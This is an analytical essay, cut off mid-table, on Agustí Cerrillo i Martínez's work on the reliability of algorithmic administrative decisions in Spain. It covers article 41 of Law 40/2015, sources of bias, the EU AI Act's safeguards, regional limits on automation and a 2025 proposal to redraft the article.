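# Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez on the reliability of algorithmic administrative decisions

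## What Cerrillo asked in 2020 and what the question means

Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez, who also publishes as Cerrillo-i-Martínez and Cerrillo Martínez, is professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Barcelona. He studies how public authorities use electronic means and artificial intelligence (AI). In the title of a 2020 article, he asked whether the decisions these authorities make by algorithm are reliable.

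An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on a particular case, such as granting a building permit, refusing a benefit or fining a driver. Because it binds people whether or not they agree, the law requires the authority to follow a procedure. The authority opens a file, gathers facts and reports, and closes the file with a resolution, which the person affected can contest before the administration and then in court. In many cases the resolution must include a statement of reasons (*motivación*), which briefly refers to the facts and the law behind it. Software can take over any of these steps, and how far anyone should rely on the result depends a good deal on the step and the kind of software.

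### Automated action under Law 40/2015

Article 41.1 of Law 40/2015, Spain's statute on the public sector, defines automated administrative action as an act that an authority carries out wholly by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, with no public employee directly involved. Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026) examines the three parts of this definition separately in *Spain*, a report on Spanish law that he finished in October 2024.

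The law does not define "electronic means". In *Actividad administrativa automatizada y utilización de algoritmos*, Cerrillo i Martínez looks for guidance in the repealed Law 11/2007, which defined them as any mechanism, equipment or system that produces, stores or transmits documents and data. That definition covers both a script that numbers the pages of a file and a neural network that predicts fraud.

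The requirement of an administrative procedure narrows the scope further. It covers every stage from the opening of a file to its resolution, but excludes much of what authorities now do by machine, such as running transport services in a "smart city". Cerrillo thinks that automation in a wider sense includes those services.

Although no public employee makes the decision, people still write the specifications, program the system and supervise it. Before automating anything, the authority must name the bodies responsible for programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and the body that will answer legal challenges. Some jurists once doubted that this human involvement was enough. Parada Vázquez argued in 1999 that an administrative act expresses a will, and that a machine has no will. According to Cerrillo, that objection no longer prevails, and jurists now argue about which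 decisions authorities may automate, especially discretionary ones.

Article 41 therefore establishes who is responsible for the quality of an automated decision, but it sets no minimum standard for that quality. This gap is easier to understand given that the article reproduces a 2007 provision almost unchanged, and that authorities first used automation for payrolls, notifications and certificates. Cerrillo considers the article insufficient for AI.

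### Rules, data and advice

The gap matters because two kinds of program go wrong in different ways. Cerrillo i Martínez describes both in *Retos del uso de la inteligencia artificial en las administraciones públicas*, a teaching text for UOC students dated February 2020. In an expert system, the older kind, experts identify the rules and criteria for a decision and programmers write them into the software. In machine learning, the program looks for patterns and correlations in data and builds a model from them. Developers then evaluate the model statistically, improve it if necessary, and apply it to new cases.

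In a hypothetical grant scheme for households below an income ceiling, a rule-based system compares each household's income with the ceiling. If it wrongly refuses someone, either the programmer misread the rule or the income figure was wrong, and a patient official can find out which. A machine-learning system might instead estimate, from past files, how likely an application is to be fraudulent. Its developers know how often it is right over thousands of files, and they expect some errors even when it works as designed. Deep-learning systems, which use large neural networks, are commonly called "black boxes" because users cannot easily discover why they reached a particular result.

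Much public automation is still simple. A textbook chapter by Cerrillo Martínez (2026), in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, describes software "robots" that process licences for café terraces, trace insolvent people who owe the administration money, and find tourist flats missing from the register. These robots generally follow precise rules already set out in regulations. He warns that even in these cases, the absence of an employee can lead to distance, a lack of empathy or errors.

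The teaching text distinguishes programs that support a decision from programs that make one. The first group includes predictive policing, assistance for doctors and alerts about pupils likely to drop out of school. The second includes programs that allocate subsidies or evaluate teachers. Article 41 covers only programs that act alone.

Some of Cerrillo's own Spanish examples are hard to classify under that distinction. VioGén follows up cases of gender violence, RisCanvi assesses risks among prisoners in Catalonia, and Veripol looks for false reports to the police. His report on Spain lists all three as long-standing cases of automated administrative action. They meet the statutory definition only if no official intervenes between the system's output and the resulting measure. If a police officer or a prison board weighs the output first, a person has made the decision, at least formally.

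How much that formality should count is debatable. notin.es' *Necesidad de motivación e invalidez de los actos administrativos* (2021), an essay on the duty to give reasons, argues that a prediction that decisively influences an official's decision needs as much justification as a decision the machine makes alone, because otherwise nobody could check that the decision was objective. This seems right, and it makes the reliability of an advisory system a legal matter too, even though article 41 does not cover such systems.

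### What he expected of AI in 2019 and early 2020

In a short 2019 essay, *Challenges and opportunities in the use of artificial intelligence in public administration*, Cerrillo observed that AI was reaching public administrations more slowly than other sectors, though some administrations already used it to analyse data, make decisions, detect fraud and provide services. He named five difficulties: a lack of transparency, bias and discrimination, weaker guarantees in administrative procedures, liability for damage, and the effect on public employment.

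The teaching text covers much of the same ground in more detail. Its examples of discrimination are Google Photos, which confused Black people with apes, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and sexist talk from other Twitter users. These examples show that a program can absorb prejudice, but both are consumer products that made no administrative decisions, so they are little evidence of how often such prejudice causes Spanish authorities to decide wrongly. Cerrillo's general point that algorithms are only as accurate as the data they handle, and that the data often contain errors, applies better to administrative decisions.

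Cerrillo describes three kinds of opacity. Sometimes no information about an algorithm is available. Sometimes the code is available but useless to most citizens, and with complex learning systems it can be almost impossible to know which data produced a given result. Sometimes the algorithm is kept secret deliberately. A supplier may be protecting a trade secret, often through a confidentiality clause in its contract, or the authority may fear that people who know the criteria will find a way to get round them.

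The same text lists gains from using algorithms. An authority could use data it already holds to open procedures on its own initiative instead of waiting for an application. Algorithms could generate reports for the file, and the whole procedure could take less time and sometimes require fewer staff. AI could also help produce better resolutions, because it can process all the available data and the precedents. This last claim is the most relevant to reliability, and Cerrillo presents it as a possibility and cites no measurement.

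Cerrillo argues that before deciding whether to automate a decision that the legislator expected people to make, authorities should consider whether it is suitable for AI, what purpose the system would serve and what risks it carries. He also gives weight to the precautionary principle, under which an authority may restrict or reject an innovation until someone shows that it will do no harm. Applied to algorithms, this principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

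### The 2020 article

"¿Son fiables las decisiones de las Administraciones públicas adoptadas por algoritmos?" appeared in the first volume of the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, starting on page 17. This account relies on later works that cite the article, because a search did not find its full text. Those works include no definition of "reliable" or list of errors from the article.

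In the report on Spain, Cerrillo-i-Martínez cites the article when he says that there is no single answer to whether authorities may automate discretionary powers, which let them choose between several lawful decisions. The earlier chapter by Cerrillo i Martínez makes nearly the same statement and credits it to a work labelled "2020a", very probably the same article. The chapter words it as a test, under which automation is possible as long as electronic means can make decisions at least as good as those people would make. The English sentence in the report on Spain is looser, and a reader could take it to leave the matter open even where the machine does as well as a person.

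The condition allows the machine to make mistakes as long as it does no worse than the officials it replaces, so an authority that wants to meet it needs to know how well those officials decide. This is a sensible standard, because a system that makes mistakes can still be an improvement on a tired or inconsistent office, and looking impressive does not guarantee that it will be.

The word "quality" makes the question difficult. Quality can mean reaching the right outcome when the law dictates only one, but when several outcomes are lawful, someone has to say what makes one choice better than another before anyone can compare a machine with a person. Agreement with past decisions would be a poor measure, since it would reward a program for repeating officials' mistakes.

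The notin.es essay describes another part of Cerrillo's argument. It cites "Cerrillo 2020" without a title, but the page numbers it gives, 22 and 31 onwards, are consistent with an article that begins on page 17. According to the essay, Cerrillo treated the statement of reasons as a formal requirement that the administrative act itself must satisfy, and discussed two judgments from April and December 2019 by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

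The December judgment made full knowledge of an algorithm a condition of its use. This included who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reached decisions, what its priorities were and which data they had selected as relevant. The judgment required this so that someone could check the results against the law and dispute them. A program could decide as well as the best official and still fail this requirement.

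### Accurate, lawful, worthy of trust

The Spanish word *fiable* helps to explain why one article could cover both quality and reasons. It describes an instrument that gives correct readings, but the Spanish version of the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines also uses it for "trustworthy". A person who asks whether a decision is *fiable* may want to know whether the result is accurate, whether it is lawful, or whether citizens have grounds to trust it, and the answers can differ.

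Speeding fines make a good test case because Spain automated them long ago. According to the textbook chapter by Cerrillo Martínez, a state centre set up in 2007 has processed more than twenty million speeding reports automatically. Accuracy here means that the car was travelling at the speed the camera recorded. At this volume, even a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand would mean twenty thousand false accusations. A camera's reading can at least be compared with the car's true speed, but a prediction that someone will reoffend or commit fraud is harder to check, especially if the authority acts on it and so changes what happens.

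A mistaken fact will often give a court grounds to annul a decision, but a decision based on correct facts can also be unlawful if the authority gave no reasons or chose its targets in a discriminatory way. The notin.es essay cites a February 2020 judgment of the District Court of The Hague against a Dutch government system that profiled people to detect fraud. The government had used the system only in "problem neighbourhoods", and according to the essay, the court found that this criterion could lead to unjustified exclusion, discrimination and stigmatisation. On that reasoning, the system would have been unlawful even if it had detected fraud more accurately.

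Grounds for trust depend on evidence that an outsider can examine. The essay returns to the example of speed cameras. Spanish courts have held that if the authority does not show that a camera passed its periodic checks, it lacks the proof to punish the driver, even if the camera worked perfectly. After many appeals, the traffic authority began attaching the certificate for these checks to the document that opens each case. The essay suggests that decisions based on algorithms may similarly need proof that the system has passed an audit.

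It reads article 41 as requiring such an audit, whereas Cerrillo says that authorities may choose whether to carry one out. If he is right, a person who contests an algorithmic decision may find that no certificate exists. It can also be difficult to find out that an algorithm was involved. A 2021 decree requires authorities to list their automated actions on their official websites, but in October 2024 Cerrillo reported that Spain had no registry or inventory of automated actions or of the AI that its authorities use.

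## Where errors and bias come from, and the safeguards he set out in 2023

A public list of automated actions would show where authorities use algorithms, but not why those algorithms go wrong. Cerrillo i Martínez (2023) offered an explanation and a set of safeguards in *Preventing biased results and discriminatory effects of AI use in Public Administration*, a lecture he gave in Barcelona on 19 May. He later used the same title for a chapter in Ponce and Cerrillo-i-Martínez's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and the Public Sector* (2025).

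The lecture uses the definition of bias from ISO, the international standards body, which is the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. Bathroom scales are biased if they always read two kilos too heavy, but only imprecise if they sometimes read over and sometimes under. Cerrillo argues that bias can lead to discrimination when people are treated differently without an objective and reasonable cause. A program that overstates every applicant's income by 5% will wrongly refuse some people, but it treats everyone alike. If it overstates only the income of foreign applicants, it probably discriminates.

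In *Discriminación, sesgos e igualdad de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, the constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso (2023) cites the same definition and argues that most algorithmic discrimination will be "by error". If he is right, looking for errors is also a good way to look for discrimination, provided that someone records who suffers the errors.

### Three ways in

Bias can enter before anyone writes code, when officials choose an algorithm and decide how to use it. Cerrillo's example is a chatbot with a female avatar, which may reinforce a stereotype but does not make any decision wrong. The Dutch fraud-detection system is a better example, because the problem was the government's choice to use it only in "problem neighbourhoods". Cerrillo also mentions officials who are unaware of the risk of discrimination and people who rely too much on a system's output (automation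 bias).

The second source of errors and bias is the design of the algorithm. Cerrillo says that designers pass their own biases on to their models, and that because most engineers and programmers are men, they may program gender discrimination into algorithms, intentionally or not. The slides include no example of this in a public authority.

A design can also go wrong when the designer isn't prejudiced. Suppose developers want to predict fraud and measure it by past penalties. Inspectors can only penalise the fraud they find, so if they have spent years inspecting bars, the program will learn to associate fraud with bars. Bustelo Gracia (2025), in *Advancing transparent algorithmic governance*, adds that the algorithm and the program are separate sources of bias. For example, a programmer can write faulty code for a sound algorithm.

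Poor data are the third source, in simple programs as well as in machine learning. Galetta, in *Decisión administrativa algorítmica discriminatoria y datos*, describes the rule-based algorithm that Italy used under its 2015 "Good School" reform to assign teachers to schools by matching their preferences with vacancies. The vacancy data were sometimes inaccurate or out of date, and some records of teachers' training contained mistakes. The algorithm sent some teachers to schools far from where they had asked to work and could not adjust when vacancies changed during the year, and many teachers appealed.

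Galetta calls the result a peculiar kind of algorithmic discrimination. Much of it looks more like error, since she does not identify a group that fared worse than others. But the case shows that readable rules do not protect against bad data. In his chapter on automated administrative action, Cerrillo i Martínez concludes that people should make the decisions where data are scarce or poor.

His three sources are fairly consistent with the more recent list in Aventin Casanova's *Bias and discrimination in artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which names poor data quality, misuse, the underrepresentation of relevant information in the design, and an excess of irrelevant data.

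Cerrillo acknowledges that public administrations discriminated long before AI. In his view, AI increases the number of people affected, and Galetta similarly writes of a "multiplier effect". A prejudiced official harms the people whose files she handles, and a colleague may decide differently, whereas a faulty program repeats its mistake in every file that meets the same conditions. But once someone finds the fault, a single correction can stop it everywhere.

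### The facial-analysis figures

The only error rates Cerrillo gives in the lecture are for facial recognition, which he says went wrong for less than 1% of light-skinned men, 7% of white women, 12% of dark-skinned men and up to 35% of dark-skinned women. He credits the figures to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who published their study, *Gender Shades*, in 2018.

Cerrillo's four figures are correct, but they measure errors in gender classification, not facial recognition. Gender classification labels the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, while facial recognition identifies whose face it is. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Cerrillo's figures match the results for IBM, whose product misclassified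 34.7% of dark-skinned women and 0.3% of light-skinned men. All three products did worst on dark-skinned women, but the pattern for men varied. Face++ misclassified slightly fewer dark-skinned men (0.7%) than light-skinned men (0.8%).

Cerrillo attributes the gap to training data that were 75% male and over 80% white. The study mentions similar proportions as background, but they are an estimate for a public set of photographs that researchers used to compare face-recognition systems. The companies had not published their own training data. Unbalanced data are a likely cause, but the study did not test this.

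These results are now out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test within about a year and found that the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to about 17% at IBM, 4% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. It found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than others, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. That finding is closer to what a police force or border authority needs to know. None of these tests measures how often public authorities make wrong decisions, and none covers the systems on sale in 2026.

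### How a lower error rate can hide an injustice

The studies of faces show why an average can mislead. Consider an invented example, which is not Cerrillo's. An authority receives 100,000 applications for a benefit, and its officials decide 3,000 of them wrongly, with the mistakes scattered at random. A program then replaces the officials and decides only 1,000 wrongly, but all of its mistakes affect the 2,000 applicants with foreign identity documents, which it often misreads.

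| | Officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, all 100,000 applicants | 3,000 (3%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Wrong decisions, group of 2,000 | about 60 (3%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Wrong decisions, other 98,000 | about 2,940 (3%) | 0 |

Judged by total errors, the program easily passes Cerrillo's 2020 test, which requires a machine to decide at least as well as people. Yet the risk of a wrong decision for someone in the small group has risen from 3% to 50%. An authority that looked only at the total would call the program a success, which it would be for 98,000 people. The test therefore also needs a condition on how errors are distributed across groups, which the safeguards in the 2023 lecture partly supply.

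### What the five safeguards catch

Cerrillo presents trustworthiness as the guarantee against algorithmic bias and develops five safeguards from the draft AI Act: robustness, transparency, data and algorithm quality, human supervision, and governance. The Act's final wording differs in several places from the draft he used. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the final wording as it stood in July 2026.

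**Robustness.** For Cerrillo, a robust algorithm does the task it was designed for, runs securely and reliably, and does not produce unexpected results. Testing for robustness can catch crashes, tampering and odd inputs, as well as feedback loops, in which a system's biased results become the data for its next decisions. But it can miss a consistent fault. The invented program may look very stable if it misreads the same documents in the same way every day.

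Article 15 of the adopted Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance, but sets no figure. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must declare the accuracy level in the instructions. Cerrillo's slides include a draft recital warning that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy should not harm minority subgroups. Article 15 contains no such warning, and Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A buyer of the invented program could therefore see only a reassuring accuracy figure of 99%.

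**Transparency.** Cerrillo says that if people understand how an algorithm works and what data it uses, anyone can identify bias and, if necessary, prove discrimination. This is plausible for a rule-based system with a visible mistake in its rules, but "anyone" is optimistic for machine learning, where the fault may appear only in the pattern of results. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, which doesn't show that half their group was refused too.

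Cotino Hueso proposes shifting the burden of proof to the authority once the applicant brings some indication of discrimination. The authority would then have to show that its system does not discriminate. Article 13 gives the applicant little help in finding such an indication, since it requires transparency towards the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

**Data and algorithm quality.** Checks on data can find missing groups, outdated records and mistakes, and would probably have helped the Italian teachers. But they can miss bias in accurate data. In the example of the bars, even if every recorded penalty is correct, the records show where inspectors went as much as where fraud occurred. Article 10 addresses this by requiring providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination.

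The text on Cerrillo's slides said data sets should be free of errors and complete. Article 10 now adds "to the best extent possible". This is more realistic, because no large administrative register is free of errors, but it also makes a breach harder to prove.

Looking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, which authorities may not hold or may not be free to use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added article 4a to the AI Act, letting providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The regulation's recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The article permits deployers, and providers of systems outside the high-risk category, to process sensitive data for this purpose but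 does not require them to look for bias.

In the lecture, Cerrillo describes several forms of human supervision, including having a person take the final decision based on the algorithm's result and involving interested parties at stages from design to legal review. He says supervision should be more intense when a decision affects rights more heavily or involves more automation. The supervisor must also, in his view, have the data, expertise and capacity to challenge the algorithm's proposal and to identify or eliminate bias.

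A good supervisor can catch an unusual case that no designer expected, but patterns are harder to catch. An official who checked every result of the invented program would see one mistake in every hundred files on average, and after ninety-nine correct results she might well approve the next one without much thought.

The strength of this tendency among officials is less certain than the lecture suggests. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment with members of the public, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over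 discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

The adopted article 14 keeps the draft's language about automation bias. Providers must design high-risk systems so that supervisors can remain aware of this bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles come close to meeting Cerrillo's condition, although neither specifies how much time a supervisor should have for each file. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

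Cerrillo's last safeguard is governance, meaning oversight by public bodies such as Spain's AI supervisory agency. Outside bodies can look for faults that an authority does not want to find, but they can miss systems nobody has told them about. They can also miss mistakes concentrated in one group. If auditors of the invented program drew 500 files at random, they would expect to find five mistakes and might approve it. If they drew 100 files from the affected group, they would expect about fifty. Bustelo Gracia recommends independent audits that examine the algorithm, the program and the data separately. The example suggests that these audits should also break down the results by group.

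### When the AI Act's rules apply

Authorities do not yet have to comply with articles 10, 14 and 15. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before that date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that already runs a biased system could therefore go on using it without meeting these duties for more than seven years after Cerrillo's lecture.

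Some systems will remain outside them. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but, as Marchetti (2026) points out in *European Union*, it does not define an automated administrative decision. A program that only applies conditions written by people, as the Italian one did, probably falls outside the definition of AI, although the 2026 amendments list expert systems among the types of AI that assessment bodies may examine.

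### Law 15/2022

In the lecture, Cerrillo said that there were "no specific regulations" on the use of AI in public administration and no measures dealing with the prohibition of algorithmic discrimination. This was wrong for Spain, where Law 15/2022 on equal treatment, dated 12 July 2022, had addressed this subject ten months earlier. He may have meant only EU law, since the slide's heading refers to European regulation, but the same slide also cites Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights.

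His later work corrects the statement. In *El Reglamento de IA de la UE y competencias autonómicas*, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico call Law 15/2022 pioneering and the first Spanish law to determine directly how decision-making algorithms must be designed. Extremadura's *Decreto-ley 2/2023*, which the region adopted ten weeks before the lecture to promote AI, had already described the law as containing Spain's first positive regulation of AI. Cotino Hueso also argued in 2023 that many preventive duties, including impact studies, already bound public bodies that used AI.

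According to Cerrillo and Velasco, article 23 of the law requires authorities to favour mechanisms that make their algorithms take account of bias minimisation, transparency and accountability, where technically feasible. Authorities must also prioritise transparent design and decisions that people can interpret, and promote impact assessments that look for discriminatory bias.

The verbs "favour" and "promote" are weak. An authority can do both without testing a single system, and article 23 sets no limit on errors. This may be why Cerrillo overlooked the article or thought it too weak to count. But it applies now, and it covers any algorithm "involved" in a public decision. On its face, that includes simple rule-based programs and systems that only advise an official, which article 41 of Law 40/2015 leaves out.

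## Which decisions to automate: the 2025 proposal to change Spanish law

Neither Law 15/2022 nor article 41 of Law 40/2015 specifies which decisions an authority may hand over to an algorithm. *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada*, a working paper from April 2025 by Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico, aims to give authorities criteria for deciding when and how to automate. Clara Velasco teaches administrative law at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and she and Cerrillo i Martínez led a research project on AI in Spanish public administration. The paper ends by proposing a new text for article 41.

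A companion paper, *Fundamentos normativos y competenciales de la propuesta normativa* (2025), explains why this calls for a statute. Under article 105 of the Spanish Constitution, the law regulates the procedure for administrative acts, and under article 18.4 it must limit the use of computing to protect people's rights. The paper finds only a few scattered provisions on AI in public administration.

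### Where they expect AI to decide well

Cerrillo and Velasco think that AI can already produce good results, and sometimes work more efficiently than people, when decisions are simple and the data are good, even if there is some uncertainty. They expect it to do worse than people when the setting is complex or very uncertain, or when someone has to interpret a rule or weigh one right against another. They write that the results will be *poco fiables* (unreliable) if data are scarce or poor. They also doubt that AI can make good decisions where people expect empathy.

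An application for a café terrace licence can involve both kinds of decision. Checking that the tables leave two metres of pavement free is simple if the plan is accurate. But deciding whether the terrace would spoil a historic square requires judging what counts as spoiling it and how much weight to give the owner's livelihood.

They also worry that training on past data can freeze the criteria an authority uses. They draw on Juli Ponce, an administrative lawyer at the University of Barcelona, who argues that AI systems "petrify" reality and may therefore work against the constitutional duty to promote real equality. If an office has spent ten years refusing most applications from people without a fixed address, a program trained on its files will learn to do the same and continue after the office's view has changed.

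This is a serious objection to models that learn from earlier decisions. It is weaker against a rule-based program, whose rules someone can rewrite, or a language model that receives the current regulation with each file. Officials can also be slow to abandon old habits, so whether a program would be slower than they are depends on how often the authority reviews it.

### How well the evidence supports these limits

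The three works they cite on complexity and uncertainty contain little information about how often AI makes mistakes. Justin Bullock's 2019 article is mainly theoretical, Peter André Busch's 2023 study surveyed how clients perceive automated decisions, and Rohit Madan and Mona Ashok reviewed research on how administrations adopt AI.

The citation on legal interpretation is weaker still. Cerrillo and Velasco write that empirical studies show AI cannot interpret the law satisfactorily, citing a 2015 article by Joe Karaganis and Jennifer Urban, *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, in Communications of the ACM. The article is instead about the requests that rights holders can make under US copyright law to have an online service remove infringing material. Many rights holders use software to find suspected copies and send these requests. Karaganis and Urban examined 1,800 of the 108 million requests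 that Google Search received over six months in 2013. They found that 4.2% targeted the wrong content and 28.9% had features that raised doubts about their validity. In 7.3% of the sample, the material had a reasonable claim to fair use, an exception that permits some copying.

These programs looked for copies and did not try to interpret a statute, so their mistakes don't show how well a language model in 2025 or 2026 would interpret one. The article is better evidence that automation can overwhelm human review. Google removed 97.5% of what it was asked to remove, and people examined almost none of the requests in substance, because software could send them far faster than anyone could check them. A public authority that automates its fines could likewise leave its appeals office with more appeals than it can properly examine.

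More recent experiments suggest that AI can apply legal rules well. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, while the judges did roughly the opposite. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they reported that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a dispute over which state's law applied, compared with about half the time for federal judges.

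Each experiment used one invented case with undisputed facts, and neither involved an administrative file. They also do not show how a model would weigh competing rights when the law supports more than one answer. But they make it hard to maintain that AI cannot interpret law satisfactorily. They give some support to the point about empathy, although indifference to a sympathetic story is desirable in a tax assessment, even if it may be a fault in a decision about emergency housing.

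In his 2026 textbook chapter, Cerrillo Martínez makes the stronger claim that AI can make far more errors than public employees in settings with great uncertainty, or with imprecise or poor data. He cites no source for this, and uncertainty and poor data are different problems.

People do not necessarily make better decisions than machines when the outcome is uncertain. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York, where judges must predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers estimated that a machine-learning model could have cut such failures by about a quarter without jailing more people. The model had hundreds of thousands of past cases to learn from and a fairly clear outcome to predict.

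Poor data are a better reason for caution, but they mislead officials too. If a register gives the wrong income for an applicant, an official who relies on it will make the same mistake as a program. The official, however, may notice that something looks odd and phone the applicant. An authority could design a program to do something similar, such as requesting a missing document or passing the file to an official.

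Cerrillo's claim is therefore too broad as a description of AI in 2026. It may still be right about particular systems and offices, but to find out, someone would have to give the same files to the program and to officials and count the errors of each. None of the studies he and Velasco cite did this for a Spanish authority.

### What Spanish authorities use

Knowing which systems are in use would also help. Cerrillo and Velasco found little information about this, and think the only systematic study may be a 2020 report by the Catalan Data Protection Authority. That report covered one region and described systems that suggest diagnoses, predict reoffending, help pupils with dyslexia and allocate aid to dependent people. Authorities also use AI widely in taxation and social security, according to the working paper.

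Their overall impression is that Spanish authorities usually automate with rules written by people and seldom with machine learning. They give no figures and say that the information is limited. In the introduction to *La regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2025), the book that came out of their project, they describe the use of AI as still at a very early stage. Their examples include programs that predict the risk of fire in buildings, choose premises to inspect and decide which streets the police should patrol.

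If they are right, most of the limits in their paper concern systems that authorities have not yet installed. The more common risks today would be those of the Italian teacher-assignment program, which applied readable rules to incorrect data.

Local rules on automation add little information. Cerrillo and Velasco examined those of Madrid and Barcelona city councils and found that they mostly repeat article 41. The Barcelona port authority's 2023 rules for its own automated actions (*Instrucción reguladora del uso del sistema de actuación administrativa automatizada*) also open by citing article 41 and the role of electronic signatures in guaranteeing responsibility, security and integrity. A signature shows who issued a decision and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the decision is correct.

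### Legal limits on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The most important exception for public authorities applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and sets out suitable measures to protect the person's rights.

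The word "solely" excludes many, but not all, systems that advise officials. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. The same argument might apply to a public authority whose officials almost always follow a risk score.

Germany has a stricter rule. Since 2017, its administrative procedure law has allowed a fully automated act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation, meaning room to judge whether the facts fit a vague legal term. Cerrillo and Velasco point out that in Spain, by contrast, article 41 excludes no type of decision or technology, so an authority can use AI for an automated act without a new law.

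Several Spanish regions have set their own limits. Catalonia's Law 26/2010 allows automation only for acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters. Andalusia and the Balearic Islands exclude value judgments from automation. As Cerrillo Martínez describes it, Galicia's Law 2/2025 in principle restricts the use of AI for formal administrative acts to cases that need no subjective assessment of the circumstances and no legal interpretation. Castilla-La Mancha passed a similar rule in July 2025, but it also allows AI in cases that do need such assessment or interpretation if a person validates the result.

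The Catalan and Galician tests can lead to different results. A statistical model that scores applicants for a grant uses numerical parameters, so an authority could argue that it meets the Catalan test. The Galician test applies to the decision instead of the program, and it would exclude the same model if the grant depended on whether a family was in "serious need".

Like the German test, both tests have the advantage that a lawyer can apply them before anyone builds a system. But they are only rough guides to reliability. The Italian program went wrong even though its task was about as objective as a task can be. And a rule that excludes all discretion would bar a program even if trials showed that it decided more consistently than the office it replaced.

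### Ponce, Boix and Huergo

The German rule is close to what Ponce wants for Spain. In 2019 he proposed a "reserve of humanity", which would keep certain decisions for people, and recommended prohibiting AI in the exercise of discretionary powers. He argues partly that good public decisions often need empathy, which he thinks algorithms lack. Other jurists derive a similar limit from the constitutional principle of human dignity. On this view, someone who asks an authority to use its judgment is entitled to have a human being consider their circumstances, even if an algorithm would rarely make errors.

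Andrés Boix, an administrative lawyer at the University of Valencia, takes the opposite view. According to Cerrillo Martínez, Boix thinks that authorities can use AI for discretionary decisions and that it may contribute most there. A practical argument supports this view. Where the law dictates a single result, an ordinary program can often apply it, so AI adds little. Where officials have a choice, different officials may give different answers to two people in the same circumstances, and a program could at least treat them alike.

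However, Boix attaches a demanding condition. He argues that algorithms used to make administrative decisions serve the same function as regulations, so authorities should approve them through the procedure for making regulations and publish them, and courts should be able to review them as they review regulations. An affected person could then challenge the algorithm itself as well as the decision in their own case. Alejandro Huergo, of the University of Oviedo, rejects the comparison, saying that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations". In his view, an algorithm can help the authority, complement a rule or make decisions more objective.

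Cerrillo thinks each dispute probably has no single answer. On the legal nature of algorithms, he argues persuasively that they differ in design, purpose and how much they add to existing law. A program that compares a household's income with a ceiling fixed by decree adds almost nothing, so putting it through a second rule-making procedure would waste time. But if a model gives unemployment twice the weight of disability when it ranks applicants for housing, and no regulation mentions those weights, someone has made a general rule without following the required procedure.

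The Galician government's AI bill would have allowed the automation of discretionary powers in exceptional cases where the authority had already exercised all its discretion when it designed the system. That answers part of Ponce's objection, because people make the choice. But they make it once, in advance, for everyone who applies later, as a regulation does. The more an authority relies on this route, the stronger Boix's case for rule-making safeguards becomes. Ponce could still reply that a choice made in advance cannot take account of a person whose situation nobody foresaw.

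Cerrillo says that the precautionary principle and the developing capabilities of AI should guide whether discretionary decisions are automated. His position seems to have changed little since 2020. The working paper's standard for AI is still results at least comparable to those people obtain, which is close to the test he set out in 2020, and his teaching text of that year already included the precautionary principle. The later work gives more detail about the settings in which he expects AI to fail. It also reports the new regional prohibitions, but he does not adopt any of them as a general rule.

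### The redraft of article 41

The text that Cerrillo and Velasco propose keeps the permissive approach of the current article and adds duties for the authority.

| Paragraph | Article 41 now | 2025 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines automated action as wholly electronic, with no public employee directly involved | Keeps the definition and specifies that the electronic means may be based on rules, AI systems or both |
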